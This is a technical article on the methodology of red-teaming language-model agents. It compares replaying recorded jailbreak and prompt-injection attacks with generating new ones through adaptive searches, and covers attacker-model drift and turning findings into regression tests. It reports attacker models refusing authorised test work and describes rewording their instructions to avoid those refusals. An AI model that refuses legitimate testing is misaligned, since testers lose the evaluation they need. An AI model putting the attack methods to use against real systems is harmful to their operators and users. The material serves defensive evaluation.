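garak does offer both replay and regeneration for TAP. As NVIDIA's *garak.probes.tap* explains, the TAP probe writes new attacks, while TAPCached sends prepared ones from a file. Only TAPCached is active by default. A default scan therefore tests the target with TAP prompts from an earlier search, and a good result says little about how the target would handle a new search. The file name is a setting, so testers can presumably substitute their own recorded prompts.

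PyRIT keeps the most detailed record of the four, but testers can lose it by accident. Microsoft's example of resending prompts uses an in-memory database, which disappears when the program ends. PyRIT also doesn't write a report file directly, according to *PyRIT*, DefectDojo's guide to importing PyRIT results into a program that tracks security findings. Testers can keep a lasting record by using a database on disk and exporting the results they need.

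"Resuming" in PyRIT means continuing an interrupted batch of attacks, skipping those that have already finished. A tester who wants a second, independent set of results has to start a new batch, because resuming the old one would reuse its results.

Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* recommends generating a suite once, saving it and replaying it against a newly built agent, but this "replay" often regenerates the attacks. The saved suite contains goals and strategies, not the attack messages. When the tester loads it again, Crescendo, GOAT and PAIR generate new attacks for the same goals. Including a fixed first message in the suite doesn't prevent this, because the built-in strategies generate their own. Only the two scripted strategies send prepared text. The report contains the successful conversations, but the tester has to save it separately and write custom code to resend them.

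A case can therefore pass a rerun after a repair by chance. For example, if a new Crescendo search breaks an unchanged agent 60% of the time, the case will appear to be repaired in 40% of reruns. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* treats a change from a breach to a successful defence as verification of the repair, though it also warns that a pass is evidence and not a guarantee. Several reruns before and after the repair would give much better evidence.

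Scripts that process Strands results should read the "state" field, not "passed". If the attacker model refuses to take part or the target crashes, Strands usually counts the attack as an error and leaves it out of the attack success rate. The "passed" field is still always true, so a script that relies on it would count an attack that never properly tested the agent as a successful defence.

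## Choosing between replaying old attacks and generating new ones

A tester can replay old attacks to learn whether they still work, or generate new ones to learn whether an attacker with a stated budget can still find one that works. The results can differ after any change to the target. For example, a new line in the shop agent's system prompt may stop the recorded refund attack, but a new search may still find another that works.

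### Noise, cost, coverage and bias

| | Replay | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Variation in the target's replies and the judge's verdicts | The same, plus variation between searches |
| Cost of one run on the refund goal | Six customer messages | Up to ten customer messages, each written by the attacker model |
| Coverage | Only the recorded attacks | Whatever the method can reach within its budget |
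| Bias | Usually favours the changed target | Favours targets that this particular method attacks badly |

One replay takes fewer resources than one search, but replaying doesn't always take fewer resources to get the same amount of evidence. Suppose a new search gets the refund from the unchanged agent 60% of the time, while the recorded attack works 30% of the time. If an attempted repair did nothing, nine replays would all fail 4% of the time, and four searches would all fail 3% of the time. The nine replays need 54 customer messages, while the four searches need 40, plus 40 calls to the attacker model.

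Replay keeps the attack text the same before and after the change, so the tester can rule out the attack as the cause if the results shift. A tester who generates new attacks can't rule this out when the search fails.

### Why recorded attacks favour a changed target

An adaptive search shapes its attacks around the replies of one target, so the recorded attacks cover that target's weaknesses. Suppose the old agent has 20 weaknesses and the tester has recorded an attack on each. The new version also has 20, but only 10 are the same. Replaying the old attacks reveals those 10 and misses the 10 new ones, so the team may wrongly conclude that the new version has half as many weaknesses.

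Developers may also have trained the new version on the recorded attacks or written filters to catch them. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published an archive of attack prompts partly so that developers would train models on them. A model trained that way should resist those prompts, but its score on them is weak evidence of how well it resists others.

Retraining a model can change which attacks work on it, even if nobody has tried to fix a vulnerability. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with small models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and sent the 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. They called a prompt reliable on a model if at least 90% of the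 model's responses to it were not refusals. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on the other model from the same pretraining run in 75.0% of cases, and on a model from another pretraining run with the same data in 60.9%.

Much of the 25% shortfall between twins is probably sampling noise. A prompt with a true rate of exactly 90% would score below 90% in about a third of 20-sample tests. The further drop of 14 percentage points came with the new pretraining run.

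Large sets of attacks carried over better than single ones. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, and these worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run. But the best of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27% of pairs of models from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of twins. A team that keeps only its best template may therefore test a new model with an attack that is no longer the best. The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, and the judge looked only for refusals, so the figures may differ for large commercial models.

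Attacks are not always specific to the model they were generated on. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks generated on one model worked about as well on others, even though the recorded conversations contained the first model's replies.

A tester who still has access to the old version can measure the bias by running the same search on both versions and replaying both sets of successful attacks on both. Suppose the results are as follows:

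| | Repeat rate on the old version | Repeat rate on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on the old version | 40% | 20% |
| Attacks found on the new version | 20% | 40% |

Each attack set works best on the version it was generated against, and neither version is safer than the other. A tester who replayed only the first set would have reported that the failure rate had halved.

### Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter experiment

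Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks prompts containing text the target model rates as very unlikely. A fixed suffix added to every harmful request succeeded on 32% of attempts against Vicuna-7B without the filter and on none with it. Their genetic search succeeded on 74% without the filter and on 72% when they ran it again with the filter in place. A team that tested only the suffix would have concluded that the filter stopped every attack, and would have missed that the search still worked almost as well.

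The two attacks differ in the kind of text they produce as well as in whether they were replayed or regenerated, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of regeneration. The filter blocked every prompt with the suffix but none of the search's prompts, which are built from ordinary sentences, so the search didn't need to adapt to get past it.

Another part of the same study is closer to a pure test. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 100 final prompts from a search against the undefended model and sent them to the same model with each safeguard in place. They also ran a new search against each safeguard, starting from those prompts. The table shows the share of goals on which the attack succeeded.

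| Safeguard | Old attacks replayed | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 76% | 68% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 68% | 79% |
| Majority vote over garbled copies of the prompt | 54% | 60% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and replies | 1% | 3% |

With no safeguard, the old attacks succeeded on 76% of goals. Against the last three safeguards, replayed attacks succeeded less often than newly generated ones, by at most 11 percentage points. Against the filter, replayed attacks succeeded more often, by 8 points, but the filter had blocked none of the old prompts, so this difference probably reflects ordinary variation between searches. With one run of 100 goals for each safeguard, the smaller differences could also be chance.

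The old attacks therefore gave roughly correct results for all four safeguards, but the fixed suffix gave badly misleading results for the filter. This suggests that a replay set needs several kinds of attack.

Generating new attacks can also give misleading results if it uses only one method. Across three runs, the genetic search got past the guard model on 3% of attempts. An attacker model that rewrote the requests succeeded on 19%, even with a thirtieth of the budget. The guard model flagged the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model made the requests look harmless.

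### How published attacks lose force

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) argues that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness remains. *JailbreakBench* provides an early example. It included attack suffixes that researchers had optimised on Vicuna and then tried on OpenAI's models. The suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4. After the researchers published the prompts in 2024, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%. Nearly all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 had started at 4%.

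*JailbreakBench* suggests that safety patches were the likely cause of the fall. Both models were dated snapshots, so OpenAI may have changed a filter around the model and left the weights alone. The fall doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had become hard to attack, because nobody reported a new search for attacks at the same time. Replaying an attack and searching for a new one can give very different results. In the benchmark's original tests on GPT-4, a popular role-play template succeeded on none of the 100 requests, while a random search that started from a carefully tuned template succeeded on 78%.

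Fixed attacks did even worse on recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests on Anthropic models, putting each request through six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play. The disguises succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. TAP, an adaptive method, succeeded on 8.5% of the same requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

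These rates aren't directly comparable, because each request got six separate attempts with fixed disguises but only one TAP search. But even if every successful attempt had broken a different request, the disguises would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. TAP can send more than six prompts per request, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Its successes usually came in the first or second round, though, so the extra prompts probably don't explain all of it.

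A new model can also be weaker than an old one. Franco used TAP and a one-shot persuasion attack on three models. The combined success rate was 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on the newer Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 tests used a different attacker model, which may account for some of the increase. The models also failed on different kinds of requests. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as exploit development, where both Fable models almost never failed. Under the persuasion attack, Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of psychological manipulation requests. A replay set recorded on Opus 4.8 would have concentrated on requests that Fable 5.1 handles well.

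*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found a more favourable trend, with success rates generally falling on newer models. It also found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. An old attack may therefore fail on a less capable target for reasons unrelated to safety, and may start working again when the developer moves to a more capable one.

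### Static and adaptive tests of the same defences

The best-known evidence against relying on fixed attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions an attacker plants in data that a model reads). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attacks had reported success rates near zero, but those evaluations used fixed attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

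Nasr and colleagues used the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They chose from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacker model on its own successes), a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the judge.

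Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two that rely on careful prompting, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist prompt injections rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. The most resistant of four filters let 71% of attacks succeed. Another defence, which runs the model a second time to detect injected instructions, failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

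These results show that a defence can stop most fixed attacks and still fail almost completely against an adaptive attacker. How often ordinary attackers would succeed remains unclear, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing and sometimes gave the attacker a filter's confidence scores. A defence that fails after days of optimisation may still protect a shop against people seeking small refunds.

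Automated regeneration can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that people would fail too.

### Three views of repeatability

Supporters of fixed test sets want to compare systems fairly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sent the same 264 harmful requests to eight models, first unchanged and then with known single-turn jailbreaks applied. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Since the requests and judging criteria were the same, the increase measures the effect of the attacks. A separate adaptive search for each model would have made the models harder to compare, because differences in the results could come from the searches as well as the models.

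A fixed set of attacks stops being useful if developers train on it, so the benchmark's attacks are kept private, though authorised reviewers can inspect them. Even so, a model may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, and such refusals are among the possible explanations listed in the benchmark. Testers can check for this by putting a harmless request inside the same attack. For the shop, the tester would resend the six messages with a valid order number. If the agent still refuses the refund, it has learned to reject the wording and will probably turn away some honest customers.

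Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence robust on the basis of a fixed set of attacks. They say an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and that even failing to break it doesn't prove it is secure. *JailbreakBench* archives attacks to give researchers a stable basis for comparison, but its documentation lists testing a defence with only these precomputed prompts as an unsuitable use.

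NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, describes manual red teaming as a search for new kinds of failure. Repeatability doesn't matter at that stage, because a single failure shows that the failure is possible. But NVIDIA also adds the attacks it finds to garak and tries them on other models. It treats a bad score on known attacks as evidence of weakness, but doesn't treat a perfect score as evidence of security.

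These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different uses of a test. A fixed set is better for ranking systems or tracking versions, provided that nobody has trained on it and that it doesn't come from attacks on only one of the systems. It can't support a claim that attackers will fail. Testers can compromise by using the same set for every system in one round and generating a new set for the next. *Jailbreak Distillation* proposes a benchmark that can be renewed in this way. Because the sets differ, scores from different rounds are hard to compare unless the tester runs some systems on both sets.

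### Reading the two results together

A tester who runs both replays and searches gets one of four results. In the table, a replay or search "fails" only if the tester made enough attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success on the old version. For the refund attack, that means at least nine replays or four searches.

| | New search succeeds | New search fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Replay works** | The known weakness is still open, and the search can find a way in | The known weakness is still open, but the search missed it |
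| **Replay fails** | The target resists the old attack text, but a weakness remains | Neither test found a weakness within its budget |

If both the replayed attack and new searches succeed, the tester should compare their success rates with those on the old version. Suppose the refund attack's repeat rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, but 60% of new searches still get a refund. The change has made one recorded attack less reliable without making the shop noticeably safer from an attacker who adapts.

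One confirmed success shows that a weakness is still open, so if the replay works and the search fails, the tester should accept the replay's result. The search failed because its method or budget was too weak to find the weakness. The tester should therefore doubt the same search's failures on other goals and try a different method.

If the replayed attack fails but the search finds one that works, the next step is to find out which weakness the new attack uses. If it also gets a refund without an order number, the original weakness is still there. If the search was for any policy violation and the new attack instead gets the system to invent a discount, the refund repair may be sound, and the discount is a separate finding.

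When both the replayed and the newly generated attacks fail, the tester should first check that the tests could have detected a vulnerability. If the old version is still available, running both tests on it the same day will show whether the set-up works. The tester should also confirm that the recorded messages still fit the conversation, that the attacker model didn't refuse to write attacks, and that the agent still grants legitimate refunds. The report can then say that none of the 40 replays or ten ten-turn searches produced a refund. Similarly, when all 300 attempts against a heavily defended model failed, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that they had found no successful attack within their budget, rather than that the success rate was zero.

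### Dividing the budget

A reasonable rule is to run the replays first and use the rest of the budget for new searches. Each known finding needs enough replays to give a 95% chance of at least one success if its repeat rate hasn't changed. Suppose the shop can send 3,000 customer messages per release and has ten findings like the refund attack, each with six messages and a repeat rate of 30%. Nine replays of each take 540 messages, or 18% of the budget. The remaining 2,460 messages are enough for six ten-turn searches on each of 40 goals, with 60 messages to spare. If the attacker model is expensive, its calls should count towards the budget too.

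Replay takes more messages as findings accumulate, so it helps to cap it, for example at a third of the budget. To stay under the cap, the tester can keep only the most repeatable attacks on each weakness and drop those that rarely work. A six-message attack with a repeat rate of 2% needs 149 replays, or 894 messages, which would be enough for 89 new searches.

The split should also depend on what changed. After a narrow repair to the refund tool, it makes sense to raise the cap, because the main question is whether the known failure is gone. After a change of model, system prompt or filter, most of the budget should go to new searches, since the target may have weaknesses that no recorded attack covers. The same applies before the shop makes any public claim about security.

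Some of the new searches should start from the recorded attacks, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did, because a real attacker may already have prompts that worked on the old version. Others should start from scratch so that the old attacks don't narrow the search. Splitting the search budget between at least two methods is also worthwhile, since one may get past a safeguard that stops the other.

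## Keeping results comparable when the attacker model changes

The success rate of a new search depends on the attacker model as well as the target. If the shop's tester switches to a newer attacker and refunds become more common, the agent may have become weaker, or the new attacker may be better at getting refunds. Testers can't avoid switching for long, because providers retire old models and new ones are often stronger.

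### Skill and style

Changing the attacker model can change the measured attack success rate severalfold. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a case study on faithfulness, ran eight attacker models against the same targets, and the smallest was the most successful. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the attack success rate was 1.7% (95% interval 1.1% to 2.5%) with Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker and 13.0% (11.4% to 14.8%) with Phi-3.5-mini. The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

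*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that more capable models usually attack better. The researchers tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They had first fine-tuned every attacker to remove its safety training, so refusals didn't hold back the more capable ones. That may be why their results differ from those of the faithfulness study.

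Panfilov and colleagues also found that success fell rapidly once the target's score passed the attacker's. A stronger attacker may therefore help little against a target that the old attacker already beat nearly every time, but much more against one that scored slightly higher than the old attacker.

A new version may also write different kinds of attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sorted an attacker's successes into seven styles as the attacker was trained. Before training, 65% of the successes relied on changing the format of the request, and none used a hypothetical framing. Late in training, 16% relied on format changes and 63% used a hypothetical framing. The untrained attacker had only 20 successes, so its percentages are rough, but the shift continued between the early and late stages of training, which had 541 and 5,616 successes.

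Training also made the attacks on each goal more alike. In three training runs, the final attacker's attacks were less varied than the untrained attacker's on 22, 24 and 24 of the 25 goals that could be compared. A higher ASR can therefore come with a narrower search. For example, a filter against hypothetical framings might stop most of the trained attacker's successes but none of the untrained attacker's. Testers can check for this narrowing by reporting the mix of attack styles next to the ASR.

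### Attacker models that refuse

Safety training can make a model decline to write attacks, even for an authorised test. In May 2026, the security firm Dreadnode described this problem with its red-teaming agent, which takes a goal in plain language, chooses the attacks, writes the code and runs it. Dreadnode's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refused to build legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. Frontier models with strong safety training declined requests in sensitive categories such as self-harm.

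Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge when it tested Meta's Llama Scout. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) report in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that Dreadnode ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, with an attack success rate of about 85%.

Using one model as both attacker and judge makes later comparisons harder. If Dreadnode replaces Kimi, the attacks and the verdicts will change together. A tester can measure how much of any shift comes from the judging by having the new judge grade the saved replies from the old run. An agent that refuses at the planning stage causes a different problem, because it leaves no failed attack to count. The category is missing from the results, and the tester will notice only by comparing the planned goals with the tested ones.

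Strands Agents uses a Claude model for every role by default and warns that this model can decline to play the attacker. If the software passed such a refusal on to the target, the target would give a harmless answer and the result would look like a successful defence. Strands therefore uses the experiment's main model to check each attacker message for a refusal before sending it. If the attacker has declined, Strands stops the attack and marks it as errored, unless an earlier turn had already succeeded. If the check itself fails, Strands sends the message anyway and shows the number of failed checks only in the detailed version of the report.

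Many errored attacks after a change of attacker model usually mean that the new model is unsuitable, not that the target is robust. If the attacker refuses, Strands Agents recommends a less safety-tuned or open-weight model. But weaker and open-weight models also return more empty or malformed messages, which Strands also marks as errored. If those are the main problem, a model that is better at structured output will help more. The saved conversation shows which problem occurred, because a refusal leaves an entry with the declined message and a missing message doesn't.

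Test software without such a check may count refusals as failed attacks. For example, a new attacker might refuse 30 of the shop's 80 goals and succeed on 20 of the other 50. Counting the refusals as failures gives an ASR of 25%, while leaving them out gives 40%. If the old attacker never refused and succeeded on 40% of the same goals, the 25% would make an unchanged agent look much safer.

Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the attacker probably refused the most harmful goals, and the agent may be better or worse at resisting those. The ASR for all 80 goals could be anywhere from 25%, if attacks on the 30 refused goals would all have failed, to 62.5%, if they would all have succeeded. The tester can narrow this range by giving the refused goals to another attacker. Two attackers can be compared on just the goals that both attempted.

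Some researchers reword the attacker's instructions to prevent refusals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) described the task to the attacker as a defensive security assessment in a sandbox. Rewording may also change the attacks, so the tester should treat the reworded attacker as a new version.

Service failures can look like refusals. In Erdem's 400-run study, 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An early draft counted them as safety refusals and reported a 42% refusal rate. The failures cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs, and the other 61 all exploited every planted weakness. The reported 61% success rate therefore reflects the state of the servers that night more than the attacker's skill. Erdem's software didn't retry the overloaded calls. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*,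 Strands retries calls that the provider throttles.

### Retired attackers

A tester who relies on a hosted attacker model will eventually lose access to it. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and it withdrew both on 15 June. It withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 in August and, with two months' notice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. It plans to withdraw Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. These five models will have lasted 12 to 15 months from the dates in their snapshot names, so a team that tests every quarter can expect to use such a model for about five rounds.

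Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but testers can't rely on regaining access.

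Erdem ran the Claude Sonnet 4 attacks on 26 and 27 March 2026. An audit later found that the software had left Claude at its default temperature of 1.0, while the other three attackers ran at 0.3. Erdem planned to repeat the test at temperature 0, but since 15 June this has not been possible with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own API.

An open-weight attacker avoids this problem because the tester can keep the files. The tester can also adapt it to the role, and Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 examples to remove the safety training from their attackers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that attackers trained for red teaming succeeded more often than Qwen3-8B without that training, even on kinds of goals they hadn't been trained on. But when the researchers added a reward for variety, some training runs collapsed and produced very poor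 attackers. Repeating the training may produce a different attacker, so a tester who trains one should keep the finished weights.

The drawback of a stored attacker is that it doesn't improve while the targets do. Its success rate may fall to almost nothing even if a stronger attacker would still succeed often. It makes sense to use a stored open-weight attacker to track changes between releases, and the strongest hosted attacker that accepts the role to look for new failures. The tester should report the two results separately. Once the stored attacker succeeds on only two or three of 80 goals, its success rate can hardly show further improvement in the target, and the tester needs a stronger attacker.

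### Private attackers

Outsiders can't rerun an attacker that its developer keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI keeps the model internal so that malicious users can't exploit its abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company refuses to release it.

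OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure measures resistance to a familiar attacker. The model may do worse against an equally skilled attacker that writes differently. Independent testers can attack GPT-5.6 Sol with their own models, but a different result wouldn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

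OpenAI also plans stronger versions of GPT-Red. If a future GPT model fails more often against a future GPT-Red, readers won't know whether the model got worse or the attacker got better unless OpenAI reports how the old and new versions of GPT-Red perform against one unchanged model.

### Bridging runs

A bridging run is a test of this kind, in which the old and new attackers both face a target that hasn't changed. For the shop, the procedure is as follows:

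1. Keep a complete copy of the agent, including its model snapshot, system prompt, tools, filters and starting data. This copy is the frozen target.
2. While both attackers are still available, run each of them on the frozen target with the same goals, budget, judge and attack code.
3. Run the new attacker on the updated agent.
4. Use the two results on the frozen target to measure the change of attacker, and the new attacker's two results to measure the change of agent.

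The results might look like this:

| | Frozen target | Updated target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 24 of 80 goals (30%) | Not run |
| New attacker | 40 of 80 goals (50%) | 36 of 80 goals (45%) |

Against the frozen target, the new attacker succeeds on 40 goals, 16 more than the old attacker did. It succeeds on 36 against the updated agent, so with the attacker held constant, the update is associated with four fewer successes. Without the bridging run, the tester would see only a rise from 24 successes last quarter to 36 this quarter, and might conclude that the update had made the agent weaker.

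The drop from 40 to 36 is too small to count as an improvement. A simple 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 10. Matching the results goal by goal can narrow the interval, but not enough to show an improvement. In the most favourable case, four goals changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If either direction were equally likely for each changed goal, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. More realistically, some goals would change in each direction. In the earlier diagnosis, two searches on an unchanged agent disagreed on 20 of 100 goals, which is equivalent to 16 of 80, and a net change of four among 16 disagreements is ordinary. By contrast, the interval for the change of attacker runs from a rise of about 5 points to a rise of about 35, so the new attacker is probably stronger on this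 target.

The tester shouldn't use the ratio of 40 to 24 to convert other old results. If the old attacker had succeeded on 60 of 80 goals against another agent, the conversion would give 100 successes out of 80. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger attacker's advantage depends on the target, so a bridging run supports comparisons only for the target it used and others much like it.

If the old attacker is still available, running it on the updated agent fills the empty cell in the table and shows whether the update affected both attackers similarly. The old attacker might succeed on only 12 goals, half as many as before, while the new one still succeeds on 36. The update would then have stopped many of the weaker attacker's attacks but had little effect on the stronger one's, a difference that averaging the two changes would hide.

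The old attacker should succeed on the frozen target fairly often, but not nearly always. If both attackers succeed on 78 of 80 goals, the test can't show which is better. The target also needs to stay available longer than the attackers, so a self-hosted model is the safest choice. If the target has to run on a hosted model, the tester should check the model's retirement date and avoid replacing the attacker and the frozen target in the same round.

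Rerunning the old attacker is worthwhile even when the tester has its earlier results on the frozen target. If it now succeeds on 38 goals instead of 24, something else has probably changed, such as the provider's filters or the judge. If the old attacker is no longer available, the tester has to rely on the earlier results and should say so in the report.

Swapping the model name can also change the attacker's settings without the tester noticing. Besides the difference in temperature, Erdem's software kept only about the last five exchanges for hosted attackers but the whole history for the local one. The local model tried a password found on one service against another in 57% of runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. GPT-4o-mini did so in 49% of runs despite the shorter history, so history length can't fully explain the difference. But the study can't separate the effects of history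 length and model, and neither could a bridging run with the same mismatch.

### Changes in the attack code

A new version of the attack software can change results as much as a new attacker model can. Strands Agents warns that scores from its experimental red-teaming tools may change between versions. It advises teams to pin the version if an automated check depends on the scores.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that introduced them, with the original code as a reference for 22. They then tested each attack on the same kind of target and with the same settings as its paper, as far as possible. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this was because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and the results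 ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. PAIR succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 62% in the published results, and TAP 86%, compared with 94%.

The procedure also partly explains the small average. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, the system tried once more to improve it and kept the new version if it did at least as well. The system did not correct attacks that came out too strong. The second attempt, used on six attacks, cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6 and raised the average for all 30 by nearly two points.

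For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The gain was only about 5 percentage points for simple template-based attacks but nearly 49 for a complicated multi-turn attack. Papers often leave out default settings, retry rules and the exact layout of prompts. Two toolkits that both offer "Crescendo" may therefore produce different results for reasons unrelated to the attacker model.

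Bugs can have effects of similar size. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models whose weights are available, reports that correcting faults in how attack software handles tokens raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the models, test requests and attack algorithm unchanged. Its example is GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to choose a string of tokens to add to a request. Some of the strings GCG finds can't come from typed text, because the software that splits text into tokens would join the string's first token to the end of the request. Older toolkits missed this because they checked the string by itself, so an attack could seem to work in the laboratory even though no user could send it.

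*AdversariaLLM* also points out that some chat templates, which arrange the system prompt and messages before the model reads them, automatically insert the current date. A frozen target then receives different text each day even if the tester changes nothing. The toolkit saves the complete token sequence the model received at every step, so a tester can compare two runs and see the difference.

The tester can bridge a code change the same way as a model change, by running the old and new code on the frozen target with the same attacker. If both the code and the attacker have to change, it's best to change the code first and measure the effect before replacing the attacker. Otherwise the bridging run will show only their combined effect.

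## Turning an adaptively found attack into a regression test

A regression test made from a finding doesn't need the attacker model, so it still works after the provider retires that model. Saving the conversation isn't enough, though, because the refund attack fails in 28 of 40 replays even when nobody has repaired the agent.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes dividing red teaming into two stages. During exploration, people or automated attackers look for ways to make the system break its rules. During consolidation, the team turns some of the successful attacks into reproducible cases and adds them to its permanent test suites. A small, frozen regression suite then runs whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes.

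Nobody appears to have measured whether consolidation prevents old failures from returning. Zhou based the proposal on published work and experience with one product, and acknowledges that it still needs testing across several organisations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured only the exploration stage in *CART*. Their adaptive search found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every target they could compare, and they suggest keeping the findings as regression cases. The closest evidence on consolidation is Chawla and Koul's Chronicle experiment, whose tests detected all six faulty tools but didn't involve real models.

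### The procedure in order

1. Replay the finding to confirm it and measure its repeat rate.
2. Shorten the attack.
3. Replace any verdict on the agent's wording with a check on what the agent did.
4. Add variants that exploit the same weakness.
5. Store the test with its measured repeat rate.
6. Set a pass rule.
7. Decide when to retire the test.

The 40 replays, scored by a rule based on the tool log, have already confirmed the refund finding. If a model acted as the judge during the search, a different judge or a person should check the finding before it becomes a test. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a search that succeeded against all 36 target models. The search stops when its judge accepts a reply, and the same judge supplies the reported success rate, so any reply it wrongly accepts counts as a success.

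A judge's opinion also cannot replace the replays. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' system rates the reproducibility of each finding after seeing only one run.

### Shortening the attack

A shorter attack takes less time to replay and makes the cause of the failure easier to see. The standard way to shorten one is delta debugging, in which software removes part of a failing input and reruns the test. If the failure still occurs, the part stays out. Otherwise, the software restores it. The software tries large parts first and then smaller ones, until removing any single element would make the failure disappear. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) calls such an input 1-minimal and explains that developers first used the method on Mozilla browser bug reports, which often contained long web pages full of irrelevant material. A 1-minimal input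 isn't always the shortest possible, because removing two elements together might still leave a working attack.

Researchers now apply delta debugging to language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut unnecessary examples from prompts, and *DDOR* (2026) uses it to find the phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request.

Delta debugging assumes that one run shows whether an input fails, which isn't true of the refund attack. The tester needs about nine replays of each shortened conversation to find out whether the dropped message was necessary. Dropping each of the six messages in turn leaves five to send per replay, so the full check takes 6 × 9 × 5 = 270 customer messages. If a shortened version still works 30% of the time, there is a 4% chance that all nine replays will fail and the tester will keep a message that wasn't needed.

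The tester is more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept a much weaker attack. A shortened version that works only 5% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in nine replays, and the tester may then accept it. The final version therefore needs 40 new replays. If it works far less often than the original, the original makes a better test.

### Checking the effect

The refund test should check whether the agent called the refund tool without an order number from the customer, because what the agent says may not match what it did.

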